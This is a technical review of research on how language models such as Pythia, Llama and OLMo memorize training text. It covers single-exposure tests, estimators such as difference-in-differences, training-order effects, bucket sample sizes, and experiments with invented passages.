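Models trained with larger batches reproduced shorter stretches of a passage. At a batch size of 128, the 6.9-billion-parameter model reproduced about 12 tokens of a passage at its best point. It reproduced about 5 tokens of a shuffled passage, and this length hardly changed with batch size or model size. These are raw lengths, so the 12 tokens probably include some that the control model could also have guessed.

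Nearly every setting made memorization easier than it would have been in Pythia's original training:

| | Single-exposure test | Original training |
|---|---|---|
| Sequences per batch | 128 | 1,024 |
| Tokens per sequence | 224 | 2,048 |
| Passage's share of the batch | 1/128 | about 1/9,400 |
| Learning rate | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | about half as high |
| Optimizer averages | reset just before the passage | built up over 80,000 steps |

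Huang, Yang and Potts chose the high learning rate to make the model more likely to memorize a passage in one step. The reset probably helped too, although such a crude first update may have disturbed the model. If 12 tokens is the most that a 6.9-billion-parameter model recalls under these conditions, it is very unlikely to memorize an arbitrary passage after one exposure in real pretraining.

Recall peaked 25 to 100 steps after the exposure. The researchers attribute the delay to the optimizer's momentum, the running average m, which keeps applying a gradient after its own step. Momentum can explain only part of the delay, since with β₁ = 0.9 a gradient's weight falls to 7% of its initial value after 25 steps. The oversized first updates may also have damaged the model's general ability, and recall could have improved as the model recovered.

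Xu and colleagues found the opposite in models trained from scratch, where larger batches increased recall, mainly for texts with more than 32 exposures. The two experiments tested different things. With one exposure, a larger batch dilutes the passage in the only update that contains it. Xu and colleagues fixed the amount of computation, so a larger batch also meant fewer updates in the whole run.

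### Text that only looks memorized

The belief that models memorize text after one exposure comes largely from searches of training data. Huang, Yang and Potts ran such a search on a million sequences sampled from the Pile, and found that the 6.9-billion-parameter model could reproduce at least 32 tokens from about 9,000 of them. They checked a sample of these 9,000 and estimated that 94% appeared in the training data at least once per 5 million examples, which is about 20 times in the whole corpus. They read the remaining 6% and found four kinds of text.

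| Kind | Share | What makes it easy to complete | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 54% | The prompt supplies the variable parts of a fixed form | Program code in which a "get" function is followed by the matching "set" function |
| Variation | 21% | Widely copied text with different spacing, punctuation or wording | A psalm with verse numbers |
| Induction | 17% | A sequence or repetition that continues in an obvious way | Rows of numbers that rise by one |
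| Composition | 8% | Common pieces combined by a rule shown in the prompt | Drug combinations followed by their abbreviations |

Checkpoints saved before a sequence first appeared in training could already produce it, or something close to it. Such a checkpoint serves as a kind of control without training another model. It is a weaker control when it produces only a close variant, since the model may have learned the exact wording from the later exposure. The variations also differ from the other three kinds because the model has memorized the text, but from many copies that an exact search does not count.

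Carlini and colleagues also noticed that the rare sequences memorized by their largest model tended to be easy to complete. Bordt and Pawelczyk chose 1,000 sequences that a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model could complete at step 90,000 and removed every exact copy from the training data. A model trained without those copies still completed a significant share of the sequences. The original model completed the most sequences at the checkpoint used to choose them and fewer at others, so any list chosen this way includes some sequences that the model happened to complete at that checkpoint.

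Short matches are especially unreliable evidence of memorization. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026), models received ordinary sentences as prompts, and most of the outputs that occurred in full in the training data were short ones such as "Thank you!". *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) tested the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from later entries. The model correctly completed the next 10 tokens for 7.5% of the training passages and about 1.8% of the later ones, so guessing could account for roughly a quarter of the apparent memorization. For 50 tokens, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%, so the longer test largely avoids this problem. The 12 tokens used with Pythia are near the length where guessing matters.

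Even text that a model has clearly memorized contains guessable tokens. Huang, Yang and Potts examined about 2,000 tokens from 120 sequences that the 160-million-parameter treatment model had memorized after many repetitions. The control model predicted about a quarter of the tokens correctly, so the treatment model had to learn only the other three quarters. This does not make a quarter of the sequences false positives, because a model that gets only one token in four right could not write a long passage without errors. The share of guessable tokens is probably higher for ordinary text, because the sample included shuffled passages, and for larger models, which predict text better.

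### Do models memorize rarely seen text at all?

*Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, by Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), sorts the sequences that Pythia models memorized into three groups. Models recite text that has at least six copies in the corpus, reconstruct text that follows a repeating or incrementing pattern, and recollect the rest. The recollected share of memorized sequences rose from 4.5% in the 70-million-parameter model to 11.3% in the 12-billion-parameter model, which could mean that larger models need fewer exposures to memorize a sequence.

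However, a sequence counts as recollected whenever it fits neither of the other two rules. The "get" and "set" functions above would count because they neither repeat nor count upwards. Prashanth and colleagues report that recollected code mostly follows templates that their rule doesn't detect, and that recollected prose is often legal or religious text. Larger models are better at completing such text, so the recollected share could grow with model size even if no model memorized anything after one exposure.

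Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025), in *Guess or Recall?*, tested these groups by training image-recognition networks to identify a sequence's group from the model's attention weights, which record how strongly each token draws on earlier ones. The networks often confused recollected sequences with the others, scoring 64.7% on a measure that combines misses and false alarms. They scored 89.0% or more with just three groups: guessed, recalled and not memorized. Dentan and colleagues conclude that memorization from a few exposures may be an illusion. But their evidence is about how models retrieve text, and a passage learned from two exposures could leave the same attention pattern as one learned from two hundred.

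Eichin and colleagues reach a different conclusion. They estimated how updates from other training data affect Pythia's loss on sequences with at most five copies. On average, these updates did little harm to those sequences, but they kept overwriting memorized sequences with many copies. A model could therefore retain a rare text without repetition because training on other data barely affects it.

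In the study's 1-billion-parameter model, however, the loss on the rare memorized sequences separated from the loss on comparable unmemorized ones after about 1,000 steps, less than 1% of the way through training. If a sequence's few copies are spread evenly over the run, only about one in twenty of these sequences would have appeared by then. Most of the early gap must then come from something other than training on these copies, such as near copies or predictable wording. The study had 32 sequences per group and no model trained without them, so its results don't show how many the model learned from a few exposures.

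### Later checkpoints and larger models

Huang, Yang and Potts also studied repeated exposure, inserting a passage once every 50,000 or 10,000 examples. They started from checkpoints at steps 1,000, 10,000 and 80,000 of the models with 160 million and 2.8 billion parameters. Later checkpoints and the larger model reproduced longer stretches of the passage.

Only the comparison between checkpoints separates a model's quality from its size. Within each size, the runs used the same data, learning rate, batch size and optimizer averages, and differed only in how much training the model had already had. Between sizes, several things changed at once. The 2.8-billion-parameter model had 20 exposures instead of 40 and a learning rate about a quarter as high, both of which should have reduced its recall. But its batches held 40 sequences instead of 128, so each passage made up a larger share of its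 update. The result suggests that size helps, but doesn't show by how much.

Models recalled ordinary passages better than shuffled ones, except for the 2.8-billion-parameter checkpoint at step 10,000. This fits the idea that a model fills in part of a passage from its knowledge of language. But later checkpoints also recalled more of the shuffled text, where such knowledge helps little, so better guessing cannot fully explain why they memorize more.

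### The 5% result at 70 billion parameters

The 70-billion-parameter Llama models memorized roughly 5% of articles after one pass, but this does not directly contradict the Pythia results. Huang, Yang and Potts restrict their estimate for pretraining to models below 6.9 billion parameters, and the Llama models of up to 13 billion memorized almost nothing even after six passes. *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) cites the Pythia experiment as showing that true memorization requires repetition, without mentioning the limit on model size. *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025) cites it for the claim that growing language proficiency reduces memorization late in training, although the experiment found the reverse.

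Guessable text can't explain the 5%, because Singh and colleagues found substantial recall of the randomly chosen control articles only in the 405-billion-parameter model.

Timing does not explain the gap between the experiments either. Singh and colleagues tested their models right after training. If the order was random, training continued for about 25 steps on average after an article that appeared only once. The Pythia figure is the best result over 200 steps, so its delay was at least as favourable. The short delay limits what we can infer from the 5% about pretraining, where a model has much more time to forget.

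The learning rate peaked at 3 × 10⁻⁴ in the Llama experiment, three times the rate in the single-exposure test, and Huang, Yang and Potts saw more memorization at higher rates. A high rate cannot be enough on its own, because the smaller Llama models trained at the same rates and memorized almost nothing. But it may have contributed in the 70-billion-parameter model, since the rate looks unusually high for a model of that size.

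Prior exposure is harder to dismiss, because a model can retain traces of texts it cannot recite. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) reports that Pythia's probabilities still carried a statistical trace of the order of its training data 70,000 steps later, though detecting it took tens of thousands of samples. Xu and colleagues cite work by Duan and others (2025) in which small changes to a model's parameters brought back complex sequences it had seen only once. These traces could make relearning faster. *Lost but not erased*, a 2026 study of speech models, offers only an analogy because it concerns a whole language. Models that started on German and then switched to French needed 13 to 14% fewer steps to relearn German than models without early German needed to learn it.

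Evidence on text is mixed. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) found that overlap with the original training data affected how a model learned a sequence, but repetition within the new data mattered more for whether the model memorized it. Overlap meant shared runs of eight tokens, which is much weaker exposure than training on the whole article. Prior exposure alone is also not enough, since the smaller Llama models had probably trained on Wikipedia too.

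That leaves model size, alone or together with the learning rate and prior exposure, since the larger models may have been better at predicting the articles beforehand. The Pythia experiment cannot settle this because its largest model has only 6.9 billion parameters.

The sample of 16 passages was also too small to rule out rare memorization. If a model memorized 5% of passages after one exposure, a sample of that size would include no memorized passages 44% of the time. The reported spread of 3.7 tokens around the average of 12 suggests that no passage in the sample came close to 50 tokens, if it describes variation between passages. Pythia was also prompted with at most 64 tokens and Llama with nearly 2,000, and a longer prompt gives a model many more cues.

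To separate these explanations, researchers could train a 70-billion-parameter model on a few hundred new passages once each, at several learning rates, and use the same prompts for a smaller model. The 70-billion-parameter *Apertus* model trained on book excerpts once each, but with goldfish loss. Invented documents would be suitable. *FictionalQA* (2025) reports that models completed almost none of its fictional texts before training on them, and almost none of the held-out texts at any point in training.

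## Measuring before and after: the training order of Pythia

Huang, Yang and Potts needed a second training run to find out how well Pythia would have predicted a passage without training on it. Lesci and colleagues estimated the same quantity, averaged over groups of texts, without training any model. Pythia's developers had shuffled the corpus, so at any checkpoint the model has trained on a random part of it and not yet on the rest. With the published checkpoints, researchers can therefore treat an ordinary training run as a randomized experiment on when a model trains on a text.

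The timing matters for bucket experiments too, since a higher dose usually also brings the last exposure closer to the test.

### The panel

Pythia's developers saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps of a 143,000-step run. Lesci and colleagues treated the 1,000 batches between consecutive checkpoints as one group. From each group they drew 10 batches at random, and from each batch 10 sequences of 2,049 tokens, which gave 14,300 training texts. They added 2,000 texts from the Pile's validation set, which the developers had not used for training. They then computed the log-probability of every text at 96 checkpoints, from the random starting parameters to step 95,000. Econometricians call repeated measurements of the same units a panel. This panel contained about 1.6 million measurements per model, and a single GPU was enough for all the experiments.

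The main analysis stops at step 95,000 because the training run is longer than one pass through the deduplicated corpus. After the first pass, the models trained on about half of the documents again, so a measurement taken before a text's second appearance would already include the effect of the first.

### Two estimators

Let T₀ and T₁ be the average log-probability of a group of texts at checkpoints before and after the model trains on them, and let C₀ and C₁ be the averages for the control texts at the same two checkpoints. The group's counterfactual memorization is T₁ − U₁, where U₁ is the unknown average the group would have had at the second checkpoint if the model had not trained on those texts.

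The difference estimator fills the gap with the control texts:

T₁ − C₁

This is the usual comparison between a bucket and its control set, and it is correct on average if the texts the model trained on were chosen at random.

In Pythia's case, random assignment is doubtful for the validation texts. The developers removed near copies from the training corpus but not from the validation set, so the two may differ in how much widely copied text they contain. Lesci and colleagues therefore preferred the difference-in-differences estimator, which also uses the measurements from before training. It needs two assumptions:

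1. Parallel trends: without training on the group, its average would have changed as much as that of the control texts. If U₀ is the untrained group's average at the first checkpoint, then U₁ − U₀ = C₁ − C₀.
2. No anticipation: training on a text has no effect before it happens, so U₀ = T₀.

Together they give U₁ = T₀ + (C₁ − C₀). Subtracting this from T₁ gives the estimator:

(T₁ − T₀) − (C₁ − C₀)

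An invented example shows the difference. The values are average log-probabilities in nats (units of the natural logarithm) per token.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained bucket | −2.50 | −1.90 | 0.60 |
| Control bucket | −2.45 | −2.35 | 0.10 |
| Trained minus control | −0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

After training, the trained bucket is 0.45 ahead, but it started 0.05 behind, so the corrected estimate is 0.50. The model gives the correct token a probability about 1.65 times as high as it would have without training on these texts. The trained bucket's own change of 0.60 is too large an estimate because it includes 0.10 of general improvement.

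The correction usually makes the estimate more precise as well. Suppose that log-probability varies between texts with variance σ², that the buckets contain n and m texts, and that a text's values before and after training have correlation ρ. The variances of the two estimators are then

plain difference: σ²(1/n + 1/m)

difference-in-differences: 2(1 − ρ) σ²(1/n + 1/m)

If scores vary equally across texts before and after training, the change in score has a smaller variance than the later score whenever ρ, the correlation between the earlier and later scores, is above 0.5. A correlation that high is likely, because hard texts tend to stay hard. With ρ = 0.95, the variance of the change is a tenth that of the later score, so measuring the texts beforehand improves precision as much as using ten times as many texts. The gain depends on the measure. If no article passes an exact match test before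 training, every earlier score is zero and subtracting it changes nothing.

### How the assumptions can fail in a bucket experiment

Assignment is not random if the control texts come from another source or period, as in the membership test by Ishihara and Takahashi. If their newer, unseen articles were harder by a constant amount, the difference-in-differences estimator would remove that gap. It also removes differences in starting level that arise by chance between small random buckets.

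Parallel trends is a weaker assumption than random assignment, since randomly assigned buckets have the same expected trend. But it can fail when buckets contain different kinds of articles. For example, one bucket might contain many football club articles that follow a template. Training on other Wikipedia articles would teach the model the template, and the model would improve faster on this bucket than on the rest, even at dose zero.

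Whether trends are parallel also depends on the scale. If general improvement multiplies the probability of every correct token by 1.1, a token in a hard text goes from 0.10 to 0.11 and one in an easy text from 0.50 to 0.55. Both gain the same amount in log-probability, but the token in the easy text gains five times as much in probability. Likewise, if the model is already close to reproducing the articles in one bucket, an improvement can sharply raise that bucket's exact match rate while producing no matches in the others.

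The no-anticipation assumption requires researchers to take the first measurement before any exposure. If they take it after a warm-up phase that included near copies of the test articles, T₀ already contains part of the effect, and the estimate is too small. Prior exposure during the original pretraining does not violate the assumption.

Neither estimator corrects for spillover, which would raise the control bucket and lower both results by the same amount.

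### Size, learning rate and recency

Lesci and colleagues found some memorization in every group at the first checkpoint after the model trained on it. Checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so on average this measures the effect about 500 steps after training on the group. The effect was stronger early in the run than late and roughly followed the learning rate. It then faded and levelled off after about 25,000 steps. At step 95,000, many groups no longer showed a statistically significant effect, and the most recent groups showed the strongest.

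Groups with no statistically significant effect may still have had a small one, since each group had only 100 texts. When Lesci and colleagues measured the share of correctly predicted tokens instead of log-probability, most of the immediate effect in the 410-million-parameter model disappeared.

Memorization was stronger and lasted longer in larger models, while the 70-million-parameter model showed no lasting effect. However, the models also differed in learning rate. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) lists a rate of 1 × 10⁻³ for the smallest model and 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ for the two largest. A higher rate may overwrite earlier texts faster, which could explain some of the small models' forgetting. The difference in rate cannot explain why the larger models showed a stronger effect right after training, since their lower rate should have weakened it.

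The pattern over time was similar enough across model sizes that the 410-million-parameter model's pattern predicted the 12-billion-parameter model's well. The two smallest models predicted it less well. Researchers could therefore use a small model, though preferably not one of the two smallest, to choose when to test a larger one.

Lesci and colleagues suggest that the learning rate also explains the recency effect. In their account, large updates store a new text strongly but overwrite old ones, and the smaller updates near the end leave more of the recent texts intact. Their data cannot confirm this, because in a single run a text's position determines both the learning rate when the model trains on it and the amount of training that follows.

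Varying the learning-rate schedule can separate the two. Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025) did this with models of up to 3.9 billion parameters in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*. They computed each finished model's loss on its training batches in their original order. When the learning rate dropped to 1% of its peak after 70% of the run, the model best predicted batches from shortly before the drop, and predicted those from the end less well. When the rate fell steadily to zero, it best predicted batches from slightly before the end, so models don't always retain the most recent text best.

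Their explanation starts from weight decay, which shrinks all parameters slightly at every step. The parameters at the end of a run of T steps are then a weighted sum of all the updates, in which update i has the weight

cᵢ = ηᵢλ × (1 − ηᵢ₊₁λ) × … × (1 − η_Tλ)

Here ηᵢ is the learning rate at step i and λ is the strength of the decay. An update counts for more if its learning rate was high and less if much decay followed. Bergsma and colleagues needed a second factor to predict the curves, because an early update also becomes less useful as the other parameters change after it.

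Singh and colleagues trained on their test articles for 50 steps. With a common weight decay of 0.1 and a learning rate of at most 3 × 10⁻⁴, those steps would shrink an update by less than 0.2% in total. How much an exposure counted would therefore depend almost entirely on the learning rate at that step. The learning rate fell tenfold, so these two factors alone would favour early exposures. Any recency effect would have to come from changes in the other parameters. Bergsma and colleagues fitted their formula to full training runs, so it cannot reliably estimate that effect.

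### The dispute over training order

Biderman and colleagues, who developed Pythia, had asked the same question earlier and reached the opposite answer. They expected models to memorize later texts more, because less training remains to absorb them into more general knowledge. To test this, they gave the models the first 32 tokens of every training sequence and checked whether the models reproduced the next 32. If memorized sequences are scattered evenly over the run, the number per batch should follow a Poisson distribution, the usual distribution for counts of independent rare events. This distribution fitted the counts from the 12-billion-parameter model extremely well, so they concluded that training order has little impact on memorization.

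The two studies contain conflicting advice for developers. Biderman and colleagues warned that placing sensitive text at the start or end of training would not reduce memorization, whereas Lesci and colleagues recommended placing it early. Lesci and colleagues attributed the disagreement to differences in measures and statistical methods, and they are probably right.

The Poisson comparison is a weak test for a trend. It depends only on how often each count occurs, so shuffling the batches would not change the result. Suppose a batch contains five memorized sequences on average, and the expected number rises steadily from 4.5 to 5.5 over training. The second half of the run would then contain about 10% more memorized sequences than the first, but the variance of the counts would be 5.08 instead of 5, which is very hard to see in a plot.

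The 32-token test also selects unusual texts. The search by Huang, Yang and Potts showed that most of them have many copies, so knowing the position of one copy does little to establish when the model last trained on the text. Lesci and colleagues measured randomly chosen texts, most of which the model could never recite, and could detect small changes in the probability the model assigned to them.

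But the choice of an extraction test cannot be the whole explanation. *LLM360* (2023) applied a similar test to checkpoints of the open model Amber and found that the checkpoints had memorized the latest data much more than earlier data. That test gave credit for partly correct continuations, which may have made it more sensitive.

Direct evidence comes from *Estimating the Effects of Sample Training Orders for Large Language Models* (2025), which describes retraining a model with the same batches at different positions in the training order. The model predicted a batch better when that batch came later. Biderman, also the first author of *Position*, now accepts the recency effect and writes there that later work with better methods "confirmed the original hypothesis".

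*Apertus* reports an exception. Among the 5% of inserted book excerpts that the model remembered best, those inserted in the first 9 trillion tokens scored higher than those inserted between 9 and 12 trillion. This comparison is weak evidence about the typical effect of position, because it leaves out the other 95% of excerpts and average recall was close to that of the control excerpts.

### Traces of old training

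*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* reports a lasting trace of training order in Pythia, found with a test of whether one model derives from another. The test checks whether the suspected derivative assigns higher probabilities to texts that appeared later in the original model's training. Because some texts are easier to predict than others, the researchers subtracted the log-probabilities given by a reference model trained on nearly the same data in a different order. These reference values serve a similar purpose to the measurement before training in the difference-in-differences estimator.

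One test used a checkpoint from step 140,000 to look for traces of the order in which the model saw texts before step 70,000. The probability of a correlation this strong arising by chance was about 2 × 10⁻⁶⁶, but with 40,000 short excerpts, that corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.09. Order would then explain less than 1% of the variation between texts. Old exposures can leave clear statistical traces without making any particular text noticeably easier to extract. The traces were stronger in the 6.9-billion-parameter model than in the smaller ones.

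The same test exposed an error in the Pythia collection. Lesci and colleagues had excluded the 2.8-billion-parameter model because its checkpoints did not seem to match the documented data order. The model's probabilities follow the order of the original Pile, not that of the deduplicated version named in its documentation. If Huang, Yang and Potts used these checkpoints, their 2.8-billion-parameter runs did not continue with the data that originally came next. This would have affected their treatment and control models alike. The error would invalidate an analysis based on training order, however, because it assigns the wrong training step to every text.

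Recency and dose can have similar effects on a model's activations. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on six sets of questions about people with made-up names, one set after another. A simple classifier could tell from the model's activations whether a name belonged to the first or the last set, with over 90% accuracy. After 30 more epochs on all six sets mixed together, accuracy was still about 63%, where guessing would give 50%. Training on one set for 15 epochs instead of 5 shifted its activations in the same direction as training on it more recently. It would therefore be hard to separate recency from dose in an experiment that trains on its buckets one after another, even if it ended with a mixed phase.

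Eichin and colleagues looked at what happens between exposures. The change in a text's loss in one training step is approximately the dot product of the loss gradient and the change in the parameters. The parameter change is the sum of contributions from each text in the batch, from momentum and from weight decay, so the change in loss can be split into the same parts. A contribution lowers the loss if its dot product with the gradient is negative.

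They measured how well the update from a text matched the direction that would lower the loss on that text, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. In the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, often-repeated texts that the final model could recite scored 0.3 to 0.4, rare texts it could recite scored about 0.25, and texts it could not recite scored about 0.18. The model therefore learns more from one exposure to some texts than to others, and a bucket's average hides this variation. In larger models, weight decay and training on other texts erased less of what the model had learned from often-repeated texts. This supports the finding that larger models forget more slowly.

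At step 10,000, 7% of the way through the run, the model already predicted over 80% of the tokens in the texts it could later recite. For these texts, the position of any one copy can matter little, which may be another reason Biderman and colleagues found no effect of order. However, the influence figures come from simulated updates. Eichin and colleagues inserted the texts into a late batch and computed the effect that training on that batch would have at each checkpoint, leaving out momentum.

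### How many articles a bucket needs

Even with perfect random assignment, a bucket is only a sample. If a model reproduces 10 of 200 articles, the observed rate is 5%, but the true rate for such articles could well be different. A standard 95% confidence interval, the Wilson interval, is

[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

with p = 0.05, n = 200 and z = 1.96. It runs from roughly 3% to 9%. This is the uncertainty that a single bucket of 200 would leave around the 5% that Singh and colleagues found after one pass in their 70-billion-parameter models.

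Comparing two low rates takes larger buckets. Suppose the true rate is 5% after one exposure and 2% in the control set, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The number of articles needed in each bucket is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.98) / (0.05 − 0.02)² ≈ 585

With 200 articles per bucket, the chance of detecting this difference is about 37%. A few dozen per bucket would be enough to detect a much larger difference, such as that between 5% and the 47% that Llama 2 reached after six passes. Buckets of 200 were therefore adequate for the main result on repetition but small for testing whether a single pass is enough.

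### Why more articles cannot replace more runs

These calculations treat each article as a separate piece of evidence, but all the articles in a run share the same model, learning rates and sequence of batches. A random order that happens to favour memorization can raise the rate for a whole bucket. Adding articles makes the estimate for that run more precise but doesn't show how another run would turn out.

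Suppose that a bucket's true rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. At a rate of 5%, sampling 200 articles has a standard error of 1.5 points, and the two errors combine to about 2.5. Using 20,000 articles in the same run only lowers the combined error to 2.0. Averaging five runs with 200 new articles each lowers it to 1.1, with a twentieth as many articles.

Liu and colleagues retrained a model several times on the same filtered data. The number of deleted sequences that it could still complete was fairly stable, but the sequences themselves often changed from run to run. An average over many texts may therefore be reliable even when a list of memorized texts from one run is not. Only repeated runs can show how much the average itself varies in continued pretraining.

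Results from repeated runs that start at one checkpoint still apply only to that checkpoint. Conclusions about models of a given size require several models trained from different random starts. *PolyPythias* (2025) adds 45 training runs to Pythia, for a total of ten at each of five sizes. The data order differs between runs, so the same text appears early in some and late in others. Researchers can use this to separate the effect of a text's position from the effect of its difficulty.

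### Exchanging the doses

If researchers repeat a run anyway, they can swap which bucket gets the exposures and average the two results, which cancels out differences between the buckets. Suppose that without any training a model would complete 6% of the articles in bucket A and 3% of those in bucket B, and that six exposures add 10 percentage points. In the first run, A gets six exposures and B gets none, so the model completes 16% of A and 3% of B, a difference of 13 points. In the second run, B gets the six exposures and A gets none, so the model completes 13% of B and 6% of A, a difference of 7 points. The average is 10 points, the true effect, because the initial 3-point gap between the buckets raises the first difference and lowers the second by the same amount.

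With four doses, the same idea takes four runs:

| | Bucket A | Bucket B | Bucket C | Bucket D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Run 2 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Run 3 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Run 4 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

Statisticians call this arrangement a Latin square. Every bucket receives every dose once, and every run includes every dose, so neither an easy bucket nor an unusual run can favour one dose over the others. Exchanging doses between buckets also helps when all the buckets start with an exact match rate of zero but some are easier to memorize, a difference that measuring before training would not reveal. It also gives results for each article with and without training, although random variation between runs makes a comparison for a single article unreliable.

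Each run has to start from the original checkpoint. If the second run continued from the first, its control bucket would contain articles the model had just trained on six times.

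## Invented facts repeated word for word or in paraphrase

Exchanging doses cancels out differences between buckets but not the effects of prior exposure. Texts published after the training cutoff largely avoid this problem, although a new article usually describes people and places that also appear in older texts. Invented text avoids it more fully, because no earlier document can give the date on which a made-up government of Mars took office. A model that outputs the correct date either learned it in the experiment or guessed.

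Invented text also lets researchers separate a model's memory of a passage's wording from its knowledge of the facts in it. They know every place where an invented fact appears, so they can repeat it in identical words or in new words each time and then test the model for both.

### The government of Mars

For *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write 120 short passages about things that do not exist. They added these passages to the training data while continuing to pretrain OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. OLMo's developers had published the optimizer's running averages, so the researchers could resume training without resetting them, using the original data and learning-rate schedule.

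They divided the passages into three groups of 40. The model trained on the first group ten times, once every 100 steps, with identical wording. It trained on the second group at the same steps, but with new wording each time. It trained on the third group only once. After 1,000 steps, training continued for another 1,500 on only ordinary text. A batch contained about 4.2 million tokens, so a passage of perhaps 500 tokens made up about 1/8,000 of a batch. That is close to a text's share in ordinary pretraining and far below an article's share in the Llama experiment.

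In one passage, the fortieth government of Mars, under Prime Minister Zorgon and his deputy Calidus, opens embassies on Jupiter's moons Ganymede and Callisto and signs a treaty. Each passage came with 15 probes, five of each of three kinds. A probe is a sentence without its last few words, and its score is the log-probability that the model gives to the missing words.

| Probe | End of the prompt | Tested words |
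|---|---|---|
| Same sentence as in the passage | "underwent significant political reform under" | "Zorgon's leadership" |
| Paraphrase of that sentence | "experienced substantial political transformation during" | "Zorgon's leadership" |
| Combination of facts | "a formal agreement termed" | "the Mars–Ganymede Pact" |

A model that had learned only a string of words would improve much more on the first probe than on the second. The third probe begins by mentioning diplomacy with the moons of Jupiter, and to complete it, the model has to connect the sentence about the embassies with a later one about the treaty.

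The separation is imperfect, however, because a model that had only learned to associate Martian politics with the name Zorgon would also do better on the paraphrase. Comparing "Zorgon's leadership" with "Calidus's leadership" would test the fact more strictly, because both names are in the passage. Other probes are partly guessable. For example, the answer to one is two moons of Jupiter, Ganymede and Callisto, which are among the best known.

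### Gains and losses after each exposure

After each exposure, the log-probability of the tested words rose for some steps and then fell until the next exposure. It did not fall all the way back, so the gains accumulated. They were largest for the original sentences, smaller for the paraphrases and smallest for the combinations. When the model trained on a new wording each time, the gap between the original sentences and the paraphrases almost disappeared.

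Chang and colleagues defined the immediate gain as the highest log-probability within 50 steps of an exposure minus the value just before it. For retention, they compared later values with the peak after the last exposure:

R(t) = (ℓₜ − ℓ₀) / (ℓ_peak − ℓ₀)

ℓ₀ is the log-probability before the first exposure, and ℓₜ is the log-probability t steps after the peak. If the log-probability rose from −8 to −4 and then fell to −7, a quarter of the gain would remain. The peak is the highest of 50 fluctuating values, so it is usually a little too high, which exaggerates both the gain and the loss that follows. This affects all three groups, so comparisons between them are more reliable than the absolute sizes of the gains and losses.

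The 7-billion-parameter model gained more per exposure than the 1-billion-parameter model. OLMo checkpoints after 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens gained about the same, even with equal learning rates. In the Pythia experiment, by contrast, later checkpoints reproduced longer stretches of a passage. The last Pythia checkpoint, at step 80,000, had trained on about 168 billion tokens, roughly as many as the earliest OLMo checkpoint, so both results would hold if the ability to memorize grows early in training and then levels off.

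### Do identical copies fade faster?

Identical copies produced larger immediate gains than paraphrases on all three kinds of probe. By step 2,000, about 1,100 steps after the last exposure, the two groups had reached a similar level. Chang and colleagues conclude that models forget duplicated text faster and suggest this is one reason removing duplicates from a corpus improves a model.

Their evidence is the slope of the forgetting curve. Retention fell roughly in a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of steps:

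R(t) ≈ a · log₁₀(τ/t)

The slope a is the share of the peak gain that the model loses each time the delay grows tenfold, and τ is the delay at which none of that gain would remain. The slopes below are for the 7-billion-parameter model at 500 billion tokens. The last two columns apply the formula with the fitted values of a and τ.

| Probe | Slope, identical copies | Slope, paraphrases | Left after 1,000 steps, identical copies | Left after 1,000 steps, paraphrases |
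|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same sentence | 0.25 | 0.21 | 35% | 37% |
| Paraphrase | 0.25 | 0.23 | 34% | 30% |
| Combination | 0.20 | 0.15 | 34% | 34% |

The slopes for identical copies are steeper, but after 1,000 steps the model had kept about a third of its gain in both groups. That alone would narrow the gap between them, since a lead of 1.0 in log-probability would shrink to about 0.35. In the 1-billion-parameter model at the same stage, the slopes were equal or steeper for the paraphrases. The experiment therefore shows that the advantage of identical copies is greatest right after training and small 1,000 steps later. It is weaker evidence that the model forgets duplicated text proportionally faster. The groups also contained different passages, and the researchers did not swap them between groups in a second run.

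The difference between identical copies and paraphrases also depends on batch size. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, used real papers, court opinions and medical case reports published after the training cutoff of the OLMo-2 models. They showed a 7-billion-parameter model the same six documents at every step, in batches of 64. With identical copies, the model's performance on questions requiring inference improved for about 20 exposures and then dropped sharply. With nine paraphrases in rotation, it improved for about 40. At a batch size of 256 the difference nearly vanished, probably because the extra ordinary text in each batch also prevents overfitting. Lee and colleagues use this to explain why Chang and colleagues, with batches of 2,048, found smaller gains from paraphrases, while earlier work with batches of 96 found a large benefit.

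### Spacing and the moment of testing

Chang and colleagues kept the spacing at 100 steps, so they did not measure its effect. Their forgetting curve does allow a rough estimate. Suppose that each exposure adds one unit of log-probability, that the units add up, and that each fades as in the first row of the table above, with a = 0.25 and τ = 25,000 steps. Ten exposures would then produce these total gains:

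| Steps between exposures | Right after the last exposure | 1,000 steps later |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7.6 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 3.1 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 | 1.9 |

Copies of the articles that the Llama models trained on six times were about 7 steps apart on average. In an immediate test, exposures 7 steps apart would look 2.8 times as effective as the same number of exposures 1,000 steps apart. If the test came 1,000 steps later, the ratio would be 1.9. An immediate test therefore favours closely spaced copies most, and testing at several delays would show how much of the effect lasts.

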